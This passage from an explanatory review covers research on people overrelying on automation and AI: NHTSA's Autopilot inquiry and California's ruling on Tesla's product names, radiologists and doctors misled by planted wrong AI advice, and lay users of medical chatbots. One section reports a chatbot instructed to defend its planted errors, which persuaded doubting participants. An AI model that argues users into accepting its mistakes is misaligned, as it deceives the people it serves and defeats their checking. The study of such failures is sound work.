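A written description of a failure seems to work best when drivers also experience the failure. The description prepares them for the first time it happens, and the experience keeps them from forgetting what they read. But drivers can't safely experience every important failure on real roads.

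### The Autopilot crashes

Experiments show that overestimating driver assistance can cause crashes, but they don't show how often it does. The largest official inquiry into the question was NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, which the agency closed in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside about half of them, for example because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.

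NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. It also criticised Tesla's methods for keeping drivers attentive. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more alerts, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

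The 211 crashes are good evidence that drivers often failed to intervene when they could have, but they don't show why. A driver who was watching the road and expected the car to brake may leave the same record as one who was reading a message. Both explanations can be true, since people who think a car can drive itself have less reason to put their phones away. NHTSA's conclusion about expectations is plausible, but crash records alone can't establish it. A count of crashes also doesn't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. That would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads.

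A driver's account may not establish whether the software caused a crash either. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

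NHTSA is still investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires constant supervision. Condon describes one inquiry, covering 3.2 million vehicles, into crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system didn't alert drivers to take over. A driver may know that fog is a problem but wrongly expect a warning.

### What a product name suggests

NHTSA also suggested that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system. There is some evidence that names affect what people expect. In 2019, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five driver assistance systems, identified by name but not by carmaker. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems.

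Many people had already heard of Autopilot, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of the name from that of the product's reputation. Russell and colleagues note that news articles called it "self-driving", and that one popular video showed a driver playing cards while using it. Huang and colleagues found that a car's brand helped predict how much drivers trusted its assistance system, but they didn't test the effect of names. The survey also measured people's opinions rather than how they drove.

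In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. On 16 December 2025, the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

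Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

Tesla disputes the ruling. It first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In February 2026, Tesla sued to overturn the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argues the DMV hadn't proved its case about consumers. MotorBiscuit reports that Tesla also says no one can buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated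 statements" about the technology's limits.

Tesla may be right that buyers see these statements, which could matter a great deal in deciding whether its advertising was deceptive but matters less for safety. The drivers on the Volvo researchers' test track also received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and more than a quarter of the 76 still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

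Tesla customers have also sued the company over its self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let customers in California sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because of a lack of proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. That reason does not address whether the cars could do what the statement said. The customers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

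The DMV's announcements contain no crash figures, so they don't show whether changing the names made anyone safer. Comparing crashes before and after the change wouldn't settle the question, because Tesla changed other things at about the same time. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January. In February, Tesla replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription. These changes could affect which system people use and who uses it. People who bought their cars under the old names may also keep their old beliefs about what the systems can do.

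A better test would give randomly chosen drivers the same car under different names, much as Russell and colleagues did with two descriptions. Their results suggest that a more modest name might keep drivers' hands on the wheel for longer, but provide no evidence that it would help them react faster in an emergency.

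## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and why?

In experiments, wrong AI advice often misleads clinicians, even though they have trained for years to do the task without AI. Drivers who overestimate what a car can do may have only a second or two to correct the mistake, but clinicians usually have more time. In one study, when the AI was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about four cases in five wrong, and very experienced ones got more than half wrong.

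### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what appeared to be a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system was fake, and the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

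| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice.

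The system's suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. Someone who initially considered every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should, after seeing 10 correct suggestions in a row, put the chance that the next one is correct at 11/12, or about 92%. The system then got only 70% of the next 40 right. So the radiologists probably expected too much of it, though reasonably. But because all of them saw the 10 correct suggestions first, we can't tell how much those high expectations contributed to their later errors. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second group who saw wrong suggestions from the start.

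The study also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the drop in the table combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, then right advice raised that figure by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40.

Inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms where the system's suggestion was right, so they weren't just copying it. At the rates in the table, they would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), while someone who copied every suggestion would get 70%. Like the people in the law school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, they lost accuracy by following advice in the wrong cases.

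In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the fake system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. If radiologists misrate 80% of the mammograms an AI gets wrong, an AI that errs on 30% of mammograms leads to 24 wrong ratings per 100, and one that errs on 3% leads to about 2. The second figure may be too low, because radiologists who rarely see an AI error have less reason to look for one and may miss a larger share. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but it can't show how often wrong advice misleads them in a hospital.

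### The same images with and without AI

Two smaller studies measured the effect of wrong advice more directly, by having people read the same images with and without AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On some of the scans, the AI had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI (19 of 30), but in only 23% with it (7 of 30). The rate for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and the rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Nine readers are too few to show that experience gives complete protection, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still misread more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

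An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers with AI were less likely to look at these cancers, and spent less time on them when they did look, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary screening either.

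### Explanations that reveal a mistake

Explaining why an AI reached its conclusion might help clinicians notice when the reason was bad. US guidance for medical software had called for explanations partly for this purpose. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations work.

The study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

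Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw this could have worked out that the model was responding to age rather than signs of pneumonia.

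| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, but this could easily be due to chance. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or restored more than half of what was lost.

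One possible reason is that many clinicians didn't know what to look for. Nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who doesn't know that a model can guess pneumonia from a patient's age may not recognise a highlighted bone as a warning. This would be a case of a poor mental model leading to errors, but to confirm it we would need to know whether clinicians who were aware of the problem did better.

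Heatmaps may also be a poor kind of explanation. In one experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Written explanations have had better results. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists who received advice from GPT-4, an older LLM, were most accurate when it came with step-by-step reasoning. They may have found the reasoning easier to compare with what they knew, though better overall accuracy doesn't prove they caught more of the model's mistakes.

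### Doctors who had studied AI

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

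Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

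These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since three of the six recommendations in the second group were unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who saw the errors may therefore have been larger still.

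But the doctors also caught many of the errors. On the same assumption, their first diagnosis was right in roughly 60% of the cases with flawed recommendations (90.5 − 2 × 14.4), although some of them never saw the advice. The inexperienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions. This gap doesn't show that the course helped, because the tasks are too different and the trial had no untrained group for comparison. GPT-4o's age matters less than usual here because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

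### Accepting advice without trusting it

Clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice even when they trust it less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 doctors. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. As in the mammogram study, it was correct in the first few cases. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one.

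Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They made the right decision 66% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time and rejecting every one 52%. But they seem to have learned little from the feedback. Their trust fell by only about half a point over the session, even though they had seen that the AI was wrong about half the time. Once they knew this, they had no good reason to accept a recommendation they couldn't judge for themselves.

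The participants came from a paid online panel and self-reported being nurses or doctors. Most were also judging a diagnosis, which nurses don't usually do alone. We can therefore learn little about hospitals from the exact figure of 50%. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.

### Ignoring good advice

Experiments that plant many errors in the AI's advice give people many chances to rely on it too much. When the AI is accurate, people have more chances to rely on it too little, which radiologists also do.

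In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient that the AI didn't have, or both. The patient information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The experiment involved 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026).

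Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and the AI then makes a prediction that is nine times as likely for patients with pneumonia as for those without. If the prediction is entirely new evidence, the odds should rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 3 (the square root of 9) and arrives at 75%.

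The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. An AI often responds to the same shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist noticed, so its prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. In the example, it might justify only doubling the odds, which gives a probability of 67%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and multiplies by 9 will be much too confident. Because the two mistakes can have opposite effects, the same radiologist can give too little weight to an AI that has detected something new and too much to one that repeats the radiologist's own error.

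*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared these radiologists with participants in a separate experiment on AI recommendations. Both groups gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The estimates suggest that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. If so, people may rely on AI too little partly because they underestimate its accuracy.

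Doctors may also get less from LLMs than they could. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts and never received the right answer. The trial didn't test either explanation.

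Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

### Is a wrong mental model to blame?

Several findings fit the idea that clinicians follow wrong AI advice because they have false beliefs about AI. The radiologists in the mammogram study had just seen 10 correct suggestions, most of the clinicians who saw biased predictions didn't know such bias existed, and people seem to give AI more weight when they believe it is accurate. But none of these experiments changed only what clinicians believed about an AI, as researchers did with drivers. The other explanations also have support.

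**Deference to advice.** People may follow advice because it comes from an apparent expert, whether or not the expert is an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that people had written all of it. The similar drop makes it unlikely that a special faith in machines was responsible. But the physicians could have expected too much from both sources, so their expectations may still have mattered.

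**Difficulty of checking.** Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one mostly has to guess whether the AI is right. If this is a major cause, skilled people should catch more errors, and they did in both the mammogram and aneurysm studies. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a real AI tool that suggests whether a child has autism. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of the cases right, while fully trained ones got 67%. Only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, so these percentages are very rough. Experienced people may also be more willing to disagree with a machine, whether or not they are better at checking it.

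**Saved effort.** The breast-screening readers looked less at cancers that the AI had failed to flag, which suggests that they relied on it for some of the searching. They could also have overestimated the AI, since someone who thinks it rarely misses anything has reason to search less carefully. Similarly, a pilot who doesn't expect a mode change may not look at the display that would show it. In the mammogram study, radiologists also read faster as they went along, but practice could explain this.

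**Anchoring** is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they consider, even when they know it may be wrong. It could explain why radiologists' ratings moved towards the AI's suggestions. If the doctors in the GPT-4 trial did dismiss correct suggestions, they may have been anchored on their own first impressions. Researchers could test for anchoring by showing clinicians a suggestion and telling them it is random. If it influenced them as much as a suggestion from an AI they trusted, their beliefs about the AI would be very unlikely to explain its influence.

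Of the five explanations, difficulty of checking has the best support, because the effect of experience appears in several different tasks. It can also cause errors when a doctor's expectations of the AI are accurate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 75% of the time, and the doctor can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the doctor does best by following all of them. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy would not help this doctor catch the errors, though knowing which kinds of case it gets wrong might. The problem is probably worse for patients who consult chatbots, since they usually know less medicine.

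Wrong beliefs probably matter more when clinicians can catch an error but see no reason to look for it. The breast-screening readers are a plausible example, because they found most of the same cancers without AI.

### Harm to patients

The experiments above used old images or written cases, so nobody was treated on the basis of a wrong answer. Research on real patients is much rarer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance instead of what happened to patients. About 86% reported positive results, but these included measures such as whether clinicians liked using the AI.

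The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the number of readings by 44%. If readers had often missed cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening, but such cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). The AI may still have led readers to miss some cancers, but the trial makes it unlikely that these outweighed the extra cancers found. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

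Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied an AI system for detecting blood clots in the lungs, using 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one group of hospitals. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's reported clots in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful, but the data don't show which.

Some of the radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they saw similar patients, they can't all have been relying on the AI appropriately.

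Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that death rates were roughly the same before and after the hospitals introduced the system. This makes a large increase in deaths less likely, but many things influence whether a patient dies, and a small number of deaths from wrong advice could easily go unnoticed. The study measured agreement with the AI, which doesn't show whether the AI or the clinician was right.

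A system can also perform badly for a long time without its users realising. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model made by the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. In a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge a model's overall accuracy. But the study didn't measure clinicians' decisions, and they may have recognised many of the cases the model missed.

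Using AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared only three months on either side of the change, so different patients or seasonal effects could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, those who still judged themselves by their old performance would misjudge their own abilities as well as the AI's.

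Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol in the British Medical Journal as reporting the first negligence claims against the NHS in England to name AI as a possible factor in harm to patients.

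## What happens when the public relies on chatbots?

Clinicians can compare an AI's advice with what they learned in training, but most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can't. About one in six American adults asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month in 2024, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The study tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong and where to go for treatment.

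### Medical advice from a chatbot

The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each read one or two of ten scenarios and answered as if they were the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought were relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

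Participants in three randomly assigned groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but named a relevant condition more often, a little under half the time (1.76 times the odds).

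The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario directly | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to get the facts from a participant. It fell by roughly another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation.

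The first loss arose partly because participants left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar terms, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had started suddenly. That participant got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The student had bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers from the model, but it also shows that the advice can depend on one detail that a user doesn't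 know is important.

A doctor would normally ask how such a headache began. Someone who expects a chatbot to ask too has no reason to volunteer the information, so a wrong belief about the chatbot could explain the omission. But the transcripts don't show what participants expected. They may instead have known too little medicine to see which symptoms mattered, or put little effort into describing an illness they didn't have.

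Participants also had trouble telling which suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

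People didn't learn about this problem from using a chatbot. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, but they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

Developers could also form the wrong expectations. The researchers tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Tests with LLMs playing the patient didn't predict real users' results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

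The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A chatbot that asks about missing symptoms could prevent much of the first loss. To prevent the second, the chatbot must also make clear which suggestion deserves the most attention.

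### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Participants in the medical study often failed to use correct suggestions, while people in other experiments have adopted wrong ones with great confidence.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an answer from the LLM Step 3.5 Flash.

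The researchers chose questions that this LLM would almost always get wrong, so that following its answers could not count as sensibly relying on a reliable source. The results therefore don't show how accurate people are with chatbots in general. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

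In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments, when participants had no money at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers they would have given alone.

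Guessing does no harm when a wrong answer carries no penalty, so in three of the experiments some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, people should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. In one of these experiments, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
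|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, people without AI were about as confident as they should have been, while people with AI were too confident by 56 to 66 percentage points. Answering made sense given their confidence, since someone who is 73.5% sure should expect to gain almost 5 cents by answering. But participants with AI and money at stake lost an average of about 6 cents per question (0.17 × 10 − 0.81 × 10), while those without AI lost about 1 cent.

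This is good evidence that people can make damaging decisions because they wrongly believe an AI's answer. That belief may have been reasonable, since many participants had probably used chatbots that were usually right and had no indication during the experiment that this one wasn't.

Effort and motivation also mattered. The next experiment included a reminder of the payments before every question. Participants with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who had the same payments and no AI. The payments were small, and people might be more careful if they had more to lose.

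AI advice can affect people who didn't ask for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. When no money was at stake, participants who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who didn't see it.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

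Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions from the researchers made it randomly offer either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

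The 80% figure exaggerates the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. More than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Participants with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, more than people without it, even though the chatbot was right only half the time. Access raised their success rate by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people relied on a chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, one that was right more than about 36% of the time would improve their results (14.3 ÷ 39.5). Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender can be a good policy. Surrender is more dangerous when one mistake does much more harm than one right answer does good.

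However, participants didn't seem to notice how unreliable the chatbot was. Those with access to it were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without, and receiving more wrong answers didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

The other two experiments help separate possible causes. Giving people only 30 seconds per puzzle made them less accurate, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72%) as people with unlimited time (75%). Time pressure therefore doesn't seem to explain much of this behaviour.

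In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without payments or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Many people could evidently recognise a wrong answer when they had a reason to look for one.

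We can't tell whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Money gives people a reason to think harder, while feedback can also correct their belief about the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which fits the idea that beliefs matter. But the researchers measured trust without trying to change it, so something else about these people may explain the link.

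### How people work with a chatbot that is wrong

Final answers don't show whether someone checked a chatbot's claims or just pasted them in. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Participants had 15 minutes each to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The more the errors affected someone's final work, the higher their overreliance score.

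Five patterns of behaviour were linked to these scores.

| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Copied long passages five or six times a minute without editing them | Copied less and sometimes edited what they pasted |
| Article summary and trip planning | No matching pattern | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
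| Article summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks of text | Corrected specific words and phrases |
| Survival ranking | Hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

In the last pattern, participants suspected an error and still accepted it. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and received convincing justifications. One explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me." These participants noticed problems but relied on the chatbot to check itself. That works only if the chatbot is likely to admit a mistake, and the researchers had instructed this one to defend its errors. The pattern also came from just nine participants.

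The study can't show that any of these behaviours caused the errors. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time, so someone who pasted a whole paragraph may have been trying to meet the deadline. Low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same behaviour. The researchers consider their data insufficient to predict who will overrely on a chatbot.

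In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people respond to chatbots' false statements. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully and relying on it. The participants who questioned the chatbot about the moon were sceptical and tried to verify its answer, but relied on it anyway.

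The review focuses on chatbots that an organisation provides, such as an airline's customer service assistant or an employer's information tool. People have good reason to believe these chatbots, because the organisation should know its own policies. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

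Blanchard and colleagues find that researchers seldom measure how often people check what such chatbots tell them. All 18 studies in their main comparison examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Many of the studies took place in simulated settings. The review therefore gives no overall rate of checking, but it concludes that general warnings about errors have weak and mixed effects.

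### Invented legal citations

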